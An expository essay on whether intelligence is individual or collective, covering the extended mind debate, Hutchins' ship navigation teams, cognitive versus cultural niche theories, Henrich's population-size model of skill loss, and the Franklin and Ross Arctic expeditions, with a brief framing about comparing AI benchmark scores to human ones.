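# Is Intelligence Individual or Collective? Tool Use, Innovation and the Standard for Human-Level AI

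## What it means to call intelligence individual or collective

Researchers disagree about whether the human ability to solve problems comes mainly from individual minds, which can reason about causes and improvise (the "cognitive niche" view), or from populations, whose members pass on knowledge and improve it over generations (the "cultural niche" view). The disagreement matters for testing machines because developers compare a machine's score on a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks, with a human score. The human score may come from one person working alone, a person with tools and schooling, or a group. The disagreement also affects how to interpret a high score by a large language model, a neural network trained on very large amounts of mostly human-written text. The model may have worked out the answers or drawn on what people had already worked out and written down.

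Suppose a person wants to lift a small bucket out of a tall, narrow tube. The bucket's handle is too deep to reach with fingers, and the only thing nearby is a straight piece of wire. The person bends one end into a hook, lowers it, catches the handle and pulls. Nobody showed them what to do. They noticed that a straight wire would slide past the handle and a bent one would catch it, and they chose where to make the bend. Psychologists use a version of this task to study how children invent tools.

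Much else in the episode came from other people. Others had smelted the metal and drawn it into wire, using techniques that took many generations to develop. The person had seen hooks before, on coat racks and fishing lines, and so did not have to work out that a curved end holds things. They had also learned from years of handling manufactured objects that thin metal stays bent, while string does not hold a shape and a dry twig snaps. Someone who had never seen a hook or a piece of wire might still get the bucket out, but the problem would be harder.

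Researchers distinguish individual learning, which is finding something out on one's own by reasoning or trial and error, from social learning, which is acquiring knowledge or skill from other people by watching them, copying them or being taught by them. When people keep improving what they learned from others over generations, they produce cumulative culture, which is knowledge and technology that no one person could have invented alone. Wire is a product of cumulative culture, but the idea of bending it probably isn't, since one person can think of that in a few minutes.

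Tool innovation means devising a new tool, or a new use for an object, without a demonstration. Tool manufacture means making a tool after seeing how to make it. The person at the tube innovated, even though hooks are very old, because the solution was new to them. A bystander who watched and then bent a second wire the same way would only have manufactured a tool. The two hooks might look identical, so one has to know what the maker had already seen to tell innovation from manufacture.

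### Three different claims

Someone who calls intelligence collective may mean that individuals depend on inherited knowledge to solve problems (the dependence claim). They may mean that thinking itself extends over people and artefacts, so that a notebook or a colleague is literally part of it (the extension claim). Or they may mean that the group is the right unit to measure (the measurement claim). These claims are easy to confuse. *Group-Level Cognition*, a paper on the biologist David Sloan Wilson's revival of the idea of a group mind, finds a similar confusion in the literature. Writers confuse the claim that groups have a psychology with a claim about individuals, roughly that people have some abilities that show only in groups.

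The dependence claim is the least controversial, and the wire already illustrates it. The dispute is over how much individuals add to what they inherit, and which inheritance matters most. Sterelny (2010), in *Minds*, describes people as building their own mental surroundings by making cognitive tools and assembling other stores of information that support intelligent action. Greenwood (2015), in *Is mind extended or scaffolded?*, reports Sterelny's view as being that each generation collectively hands the most important of these resources to the next. Greenwood accepts the dependence but replies that the most important resources are the ones that build brains, and that these pass from one individual to another during a child's emotional development.

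None of this requires thinking to happen outside the head. Philosophers call the more modest position embedded cognition, and the philosopher Michael Wheeler distinguishes it from extended cognition with the example of someone who handles jigsaw pieces while working out where they go. On the embedded view, the pieces help the person think, while on the extended view they are physically part of the thinking, in the same sense as neurons are.

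### The argument that thinking extends beyond the head

The best-known case for the extension claim is made in *The extended mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998), which begins with the computer game Tetris, where players fit falling shapes into gaps. One player imagines rotating a shape to see whether it will fit. Another presses a button that rotates the shape on the screen. A third, in the future, has a brain implant that performs the rotation as fast as the computer does. Rotating the shape with the implant seems to be as much thinking as rotating it in the imagination. But the button performs the same rotation as the implant. The only obvious difference is that the implant does it inside the skull, and treating that difference as decisive would assume the point in dispute.

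They conclude from this that when a part of the world does something we would readily count as thinking if it happened in the head, that part of the world is part of the thinking. Later writers call this the parity principle.

The button is useful in actual play, too. Clark and Chalmers cite 1994 calculations by David Kirsh and Paul Maglio that a player needs about 1,000 milliseconds to rotate a shape 90 degrees in the imagination, but only about 300 with the button, including 200 to select it. Kirsh and Maglio also presented evidence that players often rotate a shape to find out whether it fits, before they have decided where to put it. They called this an epistemic action, one that changes the world to make a mental task easier. The person at the tube performs one if they hold the wire against the glass to see how far down it reaches.

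Clark and Chalmers extend the argument from processing to beliefs by imagining two people who want to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in a notebook that he carries everywhere, and walks there too. We say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled the address. Clark and Chalmers think we should say the same of Otto before he opens the notebook, because the entry does for him what memory does for her.

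Clark and Chalmers count a notebook as part of its owner's mind only under certain conditions. Otto rarely acts without consulting his, can easily get at the information in it, and automatically accepts what he finds there. He also consciously accepted each entry when he wrote it down, though Clark and Chalmers are less sure that this condition is necessary. In 1998 they thought the internet would fail several of these conditions for most people.

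"The Extended Mind" argues that other people can also be part of a person's mind. In an unusually interdependent couple, one partner's beliefs may serve the other as the notebook serves Otto, provided there is enough trust and reliance, and this link depends mainly on language. The paper also suggests that the intellectual explosion in recent human evolution may owe as much to this use of language as to any separate change inside the brain. This bears on where human inventiveness comes from, but the paper offers it only as a possibility and gives no evidence for it.

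### The objection that a cause is not a part

The philosophers Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa think the whole argument rests on a mistake, which they call the coupling-constitution fallacy. They say defenders of the extended mind show that an object interacts closely with a thinker and then conclude that the object is part of the thinker's mind. *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* opens with a joke in which a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician. Nerve cells drive a muscle, but they are not part of it. Similarly, the sight of the wire may have prompted the thought of a hook without being part of the thinking.

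Adams and Aizawa say that deciding what counts as part of thinking requires a "mark of the cognitive", a theory of what separates cognitive processes from other processes. They propose that cognitive processes involve content that does not derive from convention. A stop sign means "stop" because people agreed that it should, but a pattern of brain activity has its meaning without any such agreement. The ink in Otto's notebook fails this test because written words get their meaning from a shared language. They add that brains process information on different principles from DVD players, cell phones and other devices, which is why a brain can recognise a face in varied conditions and a DVD player cannot.

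Adams and Aizawa report Clark's answer that it is unwise to rule out, without empirical research, a single science covering both Otto's notebook and his biological memory, perhaps one about how systems store, transform and retrieve information. They reply that they are going by present evidence, and that a regularity someone might one day find is not evidence now. They also concede that psychology has no well-established theory of what makes a process cognitive. In *The bounds of cognition*, Adams and Aizawa (2001) allow that thinking could cross the boundary of the skull, and deny only that anyone has made the case that it does so at present. Piredda (2017), in *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy*, defends the extended mind against both criticisms.

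The charge of fallacy is stronger against the Otto argument than against the Tetris argument. The conditions on Otto's notebook all concern how closely he and it are connected, and Adams and Aizawa say that such a connection can't show that one thing is part of another. The Tetris argument rests on a similarity between the button and the implant, so critics have to deny the similarity, as Adams and Aizawa do when they say that brains and devices work differently. Both sides, though, expect that Otto won't find the museum without his notebook, whether he has lost part of his mind or only a very useful object. Their disagreement therefore makes little difference to the question of how people come to invent tools.

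### A ship's navigation team

The cognitive anthropologist Edwin Hutchins reached a related view by studying navigation aboard U.S. Navy ships in the 1980s. *Cognition in the Wild* (Hutchins, 1995) treats the whole team on the bridge as a system that computes the ship's position, although he had expected to write about the thinking of individuals. He argues that groups must have cognitive properties that one cannot predict from those of their members, and that these depend on how the group is organised.

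In *Review Symposium*, a set of separately signed reviews of the book, Charles Bazerman (1996) describes the routine Hutchins recorded as one ship passed through San Diego harbour. A team of up to ten people fixes the ship's position, usually every three minutes. Two sailors, one on each side of the ship, sight three landmarks and read the compass bearing of each from a scale. They report the numbers over an intercom to a recorder, who writes them in a log and repeats them aloud. A plotter draws the three bearings as lines on a chart, and the ship lies inside the small triangle where they cross. Meanwhile, another sailor measures the water's depth. Nobody on the team is aware of everything that is going on at any moment.

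Two lines of bearing are enough to give a ship's position. A third exposes mistakes, because the triangle the lines form grows if any bearing is wrong. Seifert and Hutchins observed teams aboard several ships for *Learning from Error* and found surprisingly high rates of error, but the teams caught and corrected virtually all of the errors themselves. This is partly because people in different jobs see different things. The sailor taking a bearing may see only three digits, but the plotter has to treat it as a direction, and a mistake is easier to notice on a chart. Sailors also start with the simple job of taking bearings and later move up to plotting, so the person who receives a bad number usually knows from experience how someone could have produced it.

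This is good evidence that individual and group performance can differ. The team members made more mistakes than the final positions suggest, so judging the team only by those mistakes would underrate it. The study does not show that groups do better in general, because all its teams did their job satisfactorily and there was no failing team to compare them with. Hutchins also warns that two heads are not always better than one, and in his computer simulations of communicating networks, more communication did not always help.

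The study also does not show that the team has a mind. Theiner, Allen and Goldstone (2010) do connect the two ideas in *Recognizing group cognition*, treating thinking by groups as a special case of the extended mind. In *Is Distributed Cognition Group Level Cognition?*, Ludwig answers arguments of this type by pointing out that saying a group solved a problem commits us only to several people having brought about the result together. There doesn't have to be a further agent above them, even if no member could have managed alone. On that reading, we can give the navigation team a score and learn something from it without deciding where the boundary of thinking lies.

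Whether to score the individual or the team also depends on the task. According to *Learning to navigate* (Hutchins, 1993), one person navigates a ship alone most of the time. A team takes over when the ship enters or leaves port or otherwise has little room to manoeuvre, and the work may then exceed what any one person can do. A navy can therefore judge whether a ship is safe in the open ocean by testing the navigator alone, but it has to test the team to judge safety in harbour.

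The sociologist of science Bruno Latour, writing in the same review symposium, argues that major discoveries also belong to whole scientific subcultures and their instruments. He is answering an objection he expects, that sailors following a procedure are a poor guide to invention. His claim goes far beyond what the evidence from the ships can support. The team Hutchins studied did improvise as a group when a major mechanical failure forced it to find a new way of organising its work, but the sailors were rearranging a job whose charts and instruments they had inherited.

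### How the claims come apart, and what a test of one person measures

Each of the three claims can be true while the other two are false. For example, the person at the tube depends on other people's metal and hooks. That can be true even if the wire does no thinking, and testing people one at a time is still the way to find out who can make a hook.

A castaway who grew up without teachers might invent a way to count the days by moving pebbles from one heap to another. If Clark and Chalmers are right, the heaps are part of the castaway's memory. But nobody handed the method down, and there is no group whose intelligence could be measured.

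Social insects are the remaining case. Man Without Qualities' *Distributed Cognition and Extended Mind Theory* (2014) describes insects that each follow a simple rule, such as dropping a ball of mud where the chemical scent is strongest. Testing single insects would reveal little about what the colony can build, so the colony is the unit to measure. But the insects did not learn the rule from their elders, and one can explain how they build without supposing that the colony thinks.

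Psychologists have a long-established measure of intelligence in individual people, called g. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and g is the statistical factor behind that tendency. Researchers estimate it from what scores on many different tests have in common. Psychologists commonly distinguish two parts of intelligence. Fluid ability is the capacity to reason through unfamiliar problems with little help from prior knowledge. Crystallised ability is the knowledge and skill a person has built up, such as vocabulary or arithmetic. Getting the bucket out draws on both. Working out that a straight end will slip past the handle is mostly fluid, and knowing that wire keeps its shape is crystallised.

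Much of crystallised ability comes from social learning. A test that someone takes alone therefore still measures, in part, what other people taught them, and a high score is no evidence against the dependence claim. Researchers also derive g from differences between people, so knowledge that everyone in a population shares hardly affects it. If everyone who attempts the tube task has seen a hook, that experience may help all of them enormously without explaining why some solve it faster than others.

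## Theory: two explanations of human inventiveness and a model of population size

People have far more tools than any other animal. Supporters of the cognitive niche view attribute this to individual reasoning, and treat learning from others as a way to spread the results. Supporters of the cultural niche view argue that learning from others can itself produce tools that nobody would have been clever enough to design.

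### The cognitive niche argument

John Tooby and Irven DeVore proposed the cognitive niche in 1987. Their argument, as the psychologist Steven Pinker (2010) explains in *The cognitive niche*, is that almost everything an animal eats, apart from fruit, is part of another organism that would be better off keeping it. Prey therefore evolve speed, stealth and armour, and plants evolve poisons. The animals that eat them evolve better weapons, or livers that break down the poisons, which in turn favours better defences. Each step in this arms race takes many generations because it depends on natural selection.

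An animal that can reason about cause and effect can invent new ways to catch prey much faster than the prey can evolve defenses. It can imagine what would happen if it bent a branch and tied it down, build a trap that same day, and change the trap if it fails. Tooby and DeVore concluded that any ecosystem has a niche for a species that gets its food by working out how things behave, and that humans filled it.

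Pinker adds that technical know-how, cooperation between people who are not relatives, and grammatical language each make the other two more valuable. Someone who knows how to remove the poison from a plant can teach a neighbour in return for help without losing the knowledge, and language lets them explain the method in detail. On this account, people learn a great deal from each other, but what they learn began as somebody's inference.

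Cosmides and Tooby, in *Unraveling the Enigma of Human Intelligence*, think it is much harder to explain how a brain could come to reason in this way than most social scientists have assumed. They distinguish dedicated intelligence, which is good design for solving a fixed set of problems, from improvisational intelligence, which can also take advantage of new or temporary conditions. A desert ant uses dedicated intelligence when it has wandered far in search of food and walks straight home across ground without landmarks, by combining the directions and distances it has travelled. Natural selection could build this ability because ants have faced the same problem for countless generations, and a mechanism that solves only one problem can have many assumptions built in. When each problem is new, selection has far fewer regularities to build on.

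Cosmides and Tooby suggest that human improvisation may come from bundling many specialised mechanisms inside a larger system that keeps track of where and when each piece of information holds. A hunter with such a system can use the fact that there is game at one waterhole this week without expecting game at every waterhole. Cosmides and Tooby offer this only as a possibility, but they reject the view, held by many thinkers, that human minds are flexible because evolution removed our instincts and left an all-purpose learner. They also think improvisation is hard both to evolve and to program.

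Pinker illustrates the cognitive niche with an armadillo hunt by the Yanomamö of the Amazon, described by the anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon. The hunters recognise an occupied burrow by a cloud of insects that gathers nowhere else. They light material from old termite nests, which burns slowly with heavy smoke. They fan the smoke into the burrow and seal any other entrances it comes out of. Then they listen for the animal with their ears to the ground, and dig. Once, after they had dug several holes without success, a man tied a knot in the end of a vine, pushed it down the burrow and twirled it while the others listened for the knot. He laid the vine along the ground to show where the burrow ran, and they dug where they had heard the knot and found the armadillo.

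According to Pinker, the hunters had inherited some of this knowledge and improvised the rest. That is surely right, but we can't tell from the story how much they improvised. The use of the vine looks improvised, but nothing in the passage Pinker quotes shows whether the man had ever seen someone else use a vine this way. If he had, he was applying a known method rather than inventing one.

### The cultural niche argument

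*The cultural niche* (Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, 2011) begins with how much a person has to know to live anywhere. Its main example is the Central Inuit of the Arctic, whose way of life was simpler than that of foragers on the coasts of Alaska and Greenland.

A bow for hunting caribou has to be powerful enough to kill from a distance. The easy solution is a long bow of dense, elastic wood such as yew, but the Inuit had only driftwood, horn and antler, and made short bows instead. A short bow bends more sharply, so thickening it for extra power is likely to make it break. The Inuit made theirs thin from front to back and wide near the centre, with a backward curve when unstrung. They also lashed a web of sinew to the side facing away from the archer, which stretches when the bow bends, because sinew withstands stretching better than wood or antler. A family also needed waterproof boots,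 snow houses, seal-oil lamps, harpoons and a detailed knowledge of sea ice.

Boyd and colleagues' next premise is that nobody could work all this out alone. Their historical examples include the Franklin expedition, whose sailors starved where Inuit had lived for centuries, and the Polar Inuit, who lost the kayak and the bow after an epidemic.

Supporters of the cognitive niche can accept both premises, because they already agree that people learn from each other. Barrett and colleagues, who are on that side, had argued that copying spreads the effort of a discovery over everyone who uses it. Boyd and colleagues reply that easy copying does not by itself make a population any better at adapting. Suppose that knowing the right technique is worth 10 units of food and that working it out takes effort worth 2, so people who learn for themselves end up with 8. The first few people to copy them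 avoid that effort and get almost 10, so copying spreads. But as it does, more people copy other copiers, and in the meantime conditions change or people move, so more of the techniques they copy are out of date. Once copied techniques work only 80 per cent of the time, copiers also average 8, and the population does no better than it did before anyone copied.

So copying helps a population only if it also improves what there is to copy. It may do this in three ways. People can learn for themselves when the evidence is clear and copy when it isn't. They can start with a bow that others have improved and improve it a little more. They can also compare several bow-makers and copy the most successful, which doesn't require anyone to understand how bows work. A hunter who notices that his uncle's bow shoots farther might copy its thickness, its taper and the way the sinew is plaited, even if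 only the plaiting makes a difference. Someone else might take the shape from one maker and the plaiting from another, and end up with a better bow than anyone had before.

If tools come from individual insight, some people should understand why a design works and pass on the explanation, whereas if tools come from selective copying, people may use a good design for generations without knowing why it works. Boyd and colleagues point to food taboos in Fiji that keep pregnant and breastfeeding women from eating sea creatures likely to contain toxins. The taboos reduce fish poisoning, and women in the same community share them but give quite different reasons for them. This is good evidence that a useful practice can last without a shared explanation, but weaker evidence about how the practice began, since whoever started it may have noticed which fish made people ill.

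### What both sides accept

Each side accepts what the other thinks most important. Boyd and colleagues think the average human is probably smarter than the average chimpanzee at planning, causal reasoning and understanding other minds. They also say that causal understanding helps people copy a tool, because they can ignore features that don't affect how it works, such as a bow's colour. Pinker says that people acquire tools both by discovering them and by learning from others, and Barrett and colleagues describe human knowledge as building up like a ratchet. The two sides still disagree about whether tools improve mostly because people understand and redesign them or mostly because people make small variations and copy whatever works.

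Boyd and colleagues ask readers whether they could learn, on their own, everything they would need to survive in the Arctic. Almost nobody could, but the reason might vary. Some items, such as the sinew-backed bow, may be too hard for one person to invent, or there may be thousands of fairly easy items and not enough time. The philosopher Kim Sterelny (2023), in *Niche Construction, Cumulative Culture, and the Social Transmission of Expertise*, agrees that some tools, such as the Inuit three-pronged fishing spear, are beyond a single inventor, but he is more impressed by how much foragers know. He says an observant person could discover any one fact about a local plant, while forager communities typically recognise hundreds of plant species and sometimes thousands. If people fail the Arctic test only for lack of time, they might still be excellent inventors.

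### A model of population size

*Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich, 2004) expresses the cultural argument mathematically. Henrich wanted to explain why Tasmanians appear to have lost tools after rising seas cut them off from Australia, and proposed that too few people were left learning from one another.

Imagine N people learning to make fishing nets by trying to copy the best net-maker. Copying is difficult, so most of them end up worse than the net-maker they copied. But a few misremember a knot or try a variation that happens to work better, and they may surpass the best net-maker. The next generation then copies the new best net-maker, and the process repeats.

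Henrich describes the learners' results with a Gumbel distribution, which looks like a bell curve with a longer tail on the high side. α (alpha) is how far the most common result falls below the skill of the person copied, and it is large when a skill is hard to copy. β (beta) measures how much the results vary, and it is large when learners watching the same person form very different ideas of what to do. Because of the long upper tail, the average result is better than the most common one by 0.577β, so the average learner falls short of the person copied by α − 0.577β.

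The average skill of the group changes from one generation to the next for two reasons. Everyone copies someone better than average, which raises it, and everyone copies imperfectly, which usually lowers it. Henrich separates these effects with the Price equation, a general formula for how an average changes under selection and imperfect copying:

change in average skill = (best skill − average skill) − average shortfall in copying

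The remaining step is to find how far the best of N people stands above the average. In a Gumbel distribution whose most common value is a, the probability that one person's skill is below x is

exp(−e^(−(x − a)/β)).

The probability that all N people are below x is this expression multiplied by itself N times, which works out as

exp(−e^(−(x − a − β ln N)/β)),

where ln is the natural logarithm. This is the original curve moved up by β ln N. The best of N people is therefore, on average, β ln N above the average person. Putting the two parts together gives

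change in average skill = β ln N − (α − 0.577β) = −α + β(0.577 + ln N),

which is the equation Henrich published. He treats his formula for the best person's skill as a very accurate approximation, but for this distribution it is exact.

Skill grows when the result is above zero, which happens when N is greater than e^(α/β − 0.577). At exactly that size, the best new learner is on average as good as the person they all copied.

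If α is 7 times β, only about one learner in 1,100 does better than the person they copied, and average skill grows only if there are more than about 616 learners. If the skill is harder and α is 9 times β, only about one in 8,100 does better, and average skill grows only with more than about 4,550 learners. The table gives the change in average skill per generation, in units of β.

| Number of learners | Easier skill (α/β = 7) | Harder skill (α/β = 9) |
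|---|---|---|
| 100 | −1.82 | −3.82 |
| 800 | +0.26 | −1.74 |
| 5,000 | +2.09 | +0.09 |
| 1,000,000 | +7.39 | +5.39 |

A group of 800, Henrich's rough estimate for Tasmania when Europeans arrived, would slowly get better at the easier skill while losing the harder one. A small group might also lose a skill by chance, for example if the only two people who have it die young. But Henrich points out that chance losses are no more likely to affect the most complex skills, and that people could later reinvent what they had lost. In his model, people may reinvent a hard skill many times, but it fades each time because too few learners can keep it up.

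In the equation, keeping a skill depends on α as well as on the number of learners. To keep the harder skill, a group of 800 learners could grow more than fivefold, to 4,550, or stay the same size and reduce α by about a fifth, from 9β to just under 7.3β. Better teaching might do that, and so might a better understanding of how nets work. Henrich assumes that all human groups have the same mental abilities. That is a reasonable way to study the effect of population size, but it can't be used to measure how much those abilities contribute.

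### Which assumptions carry the result

The most important assumption is that α is greater than zero, so that the typical learner does worse than the person they copied. Henrich says this may not hold for simple skills, where practice and experiment can make the typical learner better than that person. Average skill would then rise in a group of any size. He thinks such cases are unusual, because within a few generations people will have made the improvements that ordinary experience suggests, leaving only the hard ones. This is plausible, but the cognitive niche view disputes something close to it, so the model can't settle the disagreement. The model does show that tools could improve even if most people never improved on what they inherited.

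The equation also uses one parameter, β, for both the "lucky errors and occasional experiments" that Henrich credits with progress. The one learner in 1,100 who makes a better net might have tied a knot wrongly, or might have spent a month thinking about the design. If improvements nearly always come from such deliberate thought, then population size matters mainly because a larger group is more likely to include a few good inventors, and a supporter of the cognitive niche could accept the whole model.

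The thresholds depend heavily on how often a learner does exceptionally well. Henrich gets much the same result with a logistic curve as with the Gumbel, but the upper tails of those two curves thin out at the same rate. The upper tail of an ordinary bell curve thins out much faster. With the same average shortfall and overall spread, a bell curve would raise the threshold for the easier skill from 616 learners to about two million. More learners would still help, but without measurements of learners' results, 616 can't be read as an estimate of how many people it takes to maintain a craft.

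The model also assumes that everyone can identify the best net-maker and learn from them, which real people often can't. Henrich notes that this assumption favours improvement, so a more realistic model would need even more learners for skill to improve. If people copy their parents part of the time, skill rises or falls more slowly, but the threshold doesn't change. N is the number of people who learn from each other, so a large population divided into isolated villages may behave like several small ones.

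If α and β are fixed, a skill improves forever in populations above the threshold size and declines forever in populations below it. Henrich expects a decline to stop once people are using simpler techniques, which are easier to copy. This would require α to fall relative to β as the skill gets simpler, which the equation does not include.

### Can a population search blindly?

In 2024 John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, objected to the idea that populations owe their inventions to the number of things their members try. Replying to Will Pearson on the forum LessWrong, he argued that even billions of people trying things blindly could not search a space with many dimensions, so invention must depend mostly on the step that generates ideas.

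For example, a device with 20 features, each of which could take any of 10 forms, has 10^20 possible designs. If ten billion people each built a different one every day, they would need about 27 million years to try them all.

Boyd and colleagues had already argued, as a partial answer, that people who start from a working bow don't have to search every possible design. Their argument is based on a geometric model that the statistician Ronald Fisher devised for genetic evolution. In this model, a very small random change to an imperfect design has about an even chance of improving it, while a large one will probably make it worse. A group that keeps the improvements and discards the other changes can therefore reach a good design without anyone planning many steps ahead.

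This works better for bows than for complicated machines. Suppose each random change is a tenth as large as the distance to the best design. If the design can vary in five ways, such as a bow's length, width, cross-section, taper and curve, then in Fisher's geometry about 46 per cent of changes are improvements. That falls to about 31 per cent if the design can vary in 100 ways, 6 per cent with 1,000, and less than one in a million with 10,000. Smaller changes would bring the chance back towards even, but each success would achieve less and be harder to notice. The calculation also assumes that the intermediate designs all work and get steadily better, but a half-built trap may catch nothing.

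But people who try to improve a tool don't usually change it at random. Boyd and colleagues describe how the Inuit of West Greenland added keels to their kayaks. When firearms arrived, hunters found that a kayak veered off course while they were aiming. In 1824 a prominent hunter named Jens Reimer tried trailing a line behind his kayak, which didn't help. He then fixed a partly submerged wooden plate to the stern, imitating the rudders on European ships, but it was noisy and tended to come loose. Younger hunters copied him anyway. Embarrassed by their crude rudders, they hid them below the waterline, where the rudders turned out to steady the kayak well enough to shoot from. Others made small improvements over the next 50 years.

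Wentworth's point fits this case well. Reimer knew what was wrong with the kayak, and both things he tried had some chance of keeping it straight. He ignored nearly everything else one could do to a boat, and without that choice there would have been nothing worth copying. But he took the idea of the plate from European shipbuilders, and the change that made it work came from younger men who were hiding poor workmanship. So several people may contribute to generating a single idea. Wentworth's objection is strong against the claim that blind variation alone produces complex tools, but it doesn't follow that each good idea comes from one mind.

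### Skills, and minds that culture helps to build

Sterelny takes a position between the two camps. He agrees that people depend on knowledge built up over generations, but he doubts that they acquire most of it by faithful copying. Some of this knowledge does consist of fixed recipes. People who eat manioc, a root containing cyanide compounds, make it safe by scraping, grating and washing it and letting the starch stand for a couple of days, and they don't need to know why this works. But making a stone handaxe is a skill. Pieces of stone differ in shape and in how they fracture, so a toolmaker who repeated someone else's exact movements would often spoil the stone. Similarly, an expert tracker can read combinations of tracks they have never seen before. A novice would learn little by copying the expert's movements, because tracking depends mainly on what the tracker notices.

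Children acquire such skills from several sources at once, which Sterelny calls hybrid learning. BaYaka children in the Congo may use any blade that no adult is using. They cut and dig with it, watch adults work in the open, and get advice from slightly older children. By the age of six or seven, they have had hundreds of such opportunities. In many forager societies, children between about 3 and 12 spend most of the day in mixed-age play groups with little adult supervision. The group remains as older children leave, so each new child can learn in it without anyone having to set it up. Sterelny thinks these arrangements do more to preserve difficult skills than any special talent for imitation does.

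If this is right, learning from others and inventing are not really opposed. Sterelny cites experiments in which the artisans who were best at reproducing traditional designs were also best at making new ones or adapting to unfamiliar materials. A person who has learned a craft in this way knows more than a set of movements, and can apply that knowledge to problems their teachers never met. He adds that some inventions make many others possible. Once people have cord, they can make nets, bags, bows and sprung traps, so an inventor in a society with cord has more good ideas within reach than an equally clever inventor in a society without it.

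The same account also changes the interpretation of α in the equation for population size. A child with hundreds of chances to practise and correct mistakes will fall less far short of an expert than one who watches a single demonstration. A well-organised childhood would therefore lower α and allow a smaller population to keep a difficult skill. This means that a low α in a real community could reflect either quick understanding or unusually good opportunities to learn. Sterelny's evidence about these opportunities comes mainly from foragers of recent times. He argues that people in the late Pleistocene, from about 100,000 years ago, must have organised learning in much the same way, since they used similar resources and needed skills at least as demanding. This is reasonable but hard to confirm, because play groups leave little archaeological evidence.

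The psychologist Celia Heyes goes further. Michael Tomasello and others hold that humans evolved special mental abilities for learning from one another, but Heyes, as Sterelny reports her view, thinks that people learn these abilities from other people too. If she is right, the ability to learn by imitation may be more like reading than like recognising faces. A fluent reader recognises a printed word the way people recognise a face, instantly, involuntarily and without being able to explain how. But reading takes years of effort to learn, and a child whom nobody teaches will probably never do it.

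Both sides could then be right that humans reason or imitate better than chimpanzees but wrong about why, because every human they compare grew up among people who already had these abilities. Cosmides and Tooby expect the main mechanisms of the mind to develop reliably in all normal humans, so it would count against their view if causal reasoning varied with teaching as widely as reading does. It would count just as strongly against Heyes's view if an ability appeared at the same age in children with very different upbringings.

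## Historical cases: stranded explorers and lost technologies

Some explorers have faced a real version of the Arctic test when they were stranded in places where local people lived well. Some isolated populations have lost tools that their ancestors used. Boyd and colleagues treat both as natural experiments, unplanned situations that may separate causes as an experiment would. If reasoning is enough, capable people should be able to work out how to live in an unfamiliar place, and a population should be able to reinvent the tools it has lost.

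### The Franklin expedition

Sir John Franklin left England in May 1845 with two Royal Navy ships, the *Erebus* and the *Terror*, to complete a sea route through the Arctic from the Atlantic to the Pacific. He had food for three years, including 8,000 tins of meat and soup, and many of his men had already worked in polar seas. After five men went home from Greenland, 129 remained. Three died in the first winter. In September 1846 ice trapped the ships off the northwest coast of King William Island and held them for 19 months. Another 21 men died, including Franklin, before Captain Francis Crozier led the last 105 ashore in April 1848. They all died after setting off south towards a river on the mainland, dragging boats on sledges.

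The Netsilik Inuit had lived in this region for centuries. Their name for the island's main harbour, Uqsuqtuuq, means "lots of fat". In winter much of that fat came from seals, which keep breathing holes open as the sea freezes. A hunter looked for holes under snow, because snow muffled his footsteps. He broke the icy cover and smelled inside to check that a seal still used the hole, then felt out the shape of the chamber below with a curved piece of antler to plan his thrust. He covered most of the hole again, fixed a bit of down over the gap and stood still in the dark, sometimes for hours, until the down moved. The head of his harpoon came off in the seal but stayed tied to a line, and he held the line until the animal tired.

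A clever sailor might have thought of waiting at a hole with a spear, but he would have been less likely to think of the down, the antler probe and the detachable head. He also needed clothes warm enough to stand there. Boyd and colleagues argue that the sailors had the same improvisational intelligence as the Inuit and two years to use it, but starved because they lacked local knowledge.

They contrast Franklin with the Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen, who spent two winters on the same island from 1903. Amundsen sought out the Netsilik, learned from them how to make skin clothing, hunt seals and drive dog sledges, and later completed the Northwest Passage. His account of the voyage describes Inuit techniques at length (Amundsen, 1907). Early in 1904, he and three of his men went out each morning with an older man named Teraiu to practise building snow houses. They learned to build one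 in about an hour and a half, though they never became expert at finding the right kind of snow. Amundsen also came to prefer loose reindeer-skin clothes to wool, which soaked up sweat and stayed wet.

This shows how quickly outsiders could learn from the Netsilik, but it doesn't show that Amundsen would have died without them. He was not stranded. According to the Fram Museum's *The Gjøa expedition 1903–1906*, the strait ahead of him was free of ice, and he stopped to make magnetic measurements. Canadian Geographic dates the first Inuit visit to late October 1903. By then his hunters had shot about 40 reindeer with rifles, on the other side of the island from where Franklin's men came ashore. He also had only six men to feed.

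### Rival explanations

John Ross's earlier expedition makes a better comparison. He and his nephew James took a party of 23 to a nearby part of the Arctic in 1829 (Bayne, 2020, *Why Ross Survived When Franklin Died*). Ice trapped their ship too, and they spent four winters there, but only three men died. About a hundred Inuit settled near the ship during the first winter. James Ross spoke their language, and the crew traded for skin clothes and large quantities of fish, including 2,800 salmon in the summer of 1831.

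The Rosses then lost contact with the Inuit and had to get through two more winters. They wore the fur clothes they had bought and caught foxes with trapping methods they had learned. They never mastered the snow house, but they used what they knew about snow to make a shelter, piling it over a frame of spars and canvas. They also had flour, vegetables and coal from an earlier shipwreck. Inuit knowledge was only part of what kept them alive, but it continued to help them after contact ended.

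The Rosses had far fewer people to feed than Franklin, which is probably the strongest objection to the claim that Franklin's men died of ignorance. Bayne thinks the land could support a settlement of at most about a hundred, including children and old people. Crozier landed with 105 grown men on a coast that the Inuit visited only in small seal-hunting parties. The Inuit who met the sailors could not have fed them all, and even 105 Netsilik hunters might have struggled there if they had arrived together with no stores. Prospect's *Glorious failures* similarly concludes that so many sick and ill-equipped men could hardly have lived off the land.

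Illness is harder to assess because searchers have never found the expedition's medical records. Twenty-four men had died before the rest abandoned the ships, so something was killing them while they still had food on board. Bayne blames much of the crew's weakness on scurvy, which is caused by a lack of vitamin C. Researchers have found no signs of it in the bones, but those signs form only when a patient starts to recover, so their absence proves little. A Glasgow team, writing in The Conversation's *HMS Terror wreck found but what happened to her doomed crew*, used almost 1,500 medical cases from nine crews sent to search for Franklin to infer what his men probably suffered. Scurvy did trouble the search crews.

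If scurvy did weaken Franklin's men, that explanation partly overlaps with the cultural one, because fresh meat prevents scurvy and the Inuit knew how to get it all winter. The Rosses' crew developed scurvy in the dark months, and all but one of the sick recovered in spring with fresh meat and exercise. Other researchers have proposed tuberculosis, which would be more independent of the cultural explanation.

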